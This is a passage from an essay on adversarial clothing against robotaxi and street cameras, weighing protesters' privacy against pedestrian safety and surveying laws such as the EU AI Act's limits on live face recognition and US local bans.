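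A protester has good reason to avoid a robotaxi's cameras, but a patterned shirt is a poor defense. It may keep the car's software from detecting the wearer, so the car might not brake for them. The cameras would still record, and an officer who watched the video would see someone in a memorable shirt. The shirt would help mainly if police ran a similar person detector over large amounts of footage and never watched the parts where it found no one. Covering the face would do more to prevent an officer from identifying the protester and would interfere less with the car's braking.

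The Los Angeles case also shows why pedestrians might want some recording, since the footage could help a pedestrian. Most of that benefit would remain under a rule that released crash video to investigators but barred police from searching a fleet's recordings for faces.

### Limiting surveillance by law

Smart argues that banning particular uses of face recognition would make the tools for evading it unnecessary. Such bans would also resolve much of the dilemma, because carmakers could improve their detectors without taking away anybody's protection. Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, says in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* that people can refuse cookies online but can't opt out of cameras in the street. A law could let them opt out or make opting out unnecessary.

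Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, stopping an imminent attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions. The ban doesn't cover searching recorded video afterwards, which has looser rules, or software that detects and follows people without identifying them. Someone in Berlin in late 2026 therefore has less reason to hide their face from a live camera, but may still want to avoid being tracked.

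Legal protection from surveillance in the United States depends on where someone lives. At least 15 states and municipalities limit or ban face recognition, according to Cone Magazine. Florida's removal of plate readers from state roads in 2026 was a strong measure, but it does little for pedestrians. In 2024, a judge in Norfolk, Virginia, barred prosecutors in a robbery case from using plate-reader data obtained without a warrant (Schneier, 2025, *Flok License Plate Surveillance*), but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

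Pressure on companies can work faster than legislation. Smart notes that several large companies stopped selling face recognition in June 2020, after researchers showed that many systems performed worse on darker-skinned people and protesters and employees objected. But other companies can still sell the technology, and those that stopped can resume once public attention fades.

Law is also least dependable where people most need to hide. The government in Albert and colleagues' scenario is unlikely to ban its own cameras, and it might ban the clothing instead. Nick Tidball, who co-founded the clothing company Vollebak, expects that clothes that worked could face a ban. In such a country, better detectors would still save lives in cars, but they would also leave protesters less protected if street cameras used them. Exporters could reduce that harm by selling the detector only as part of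 a finished braking system, but they can't withhold methods that anyone can already download.
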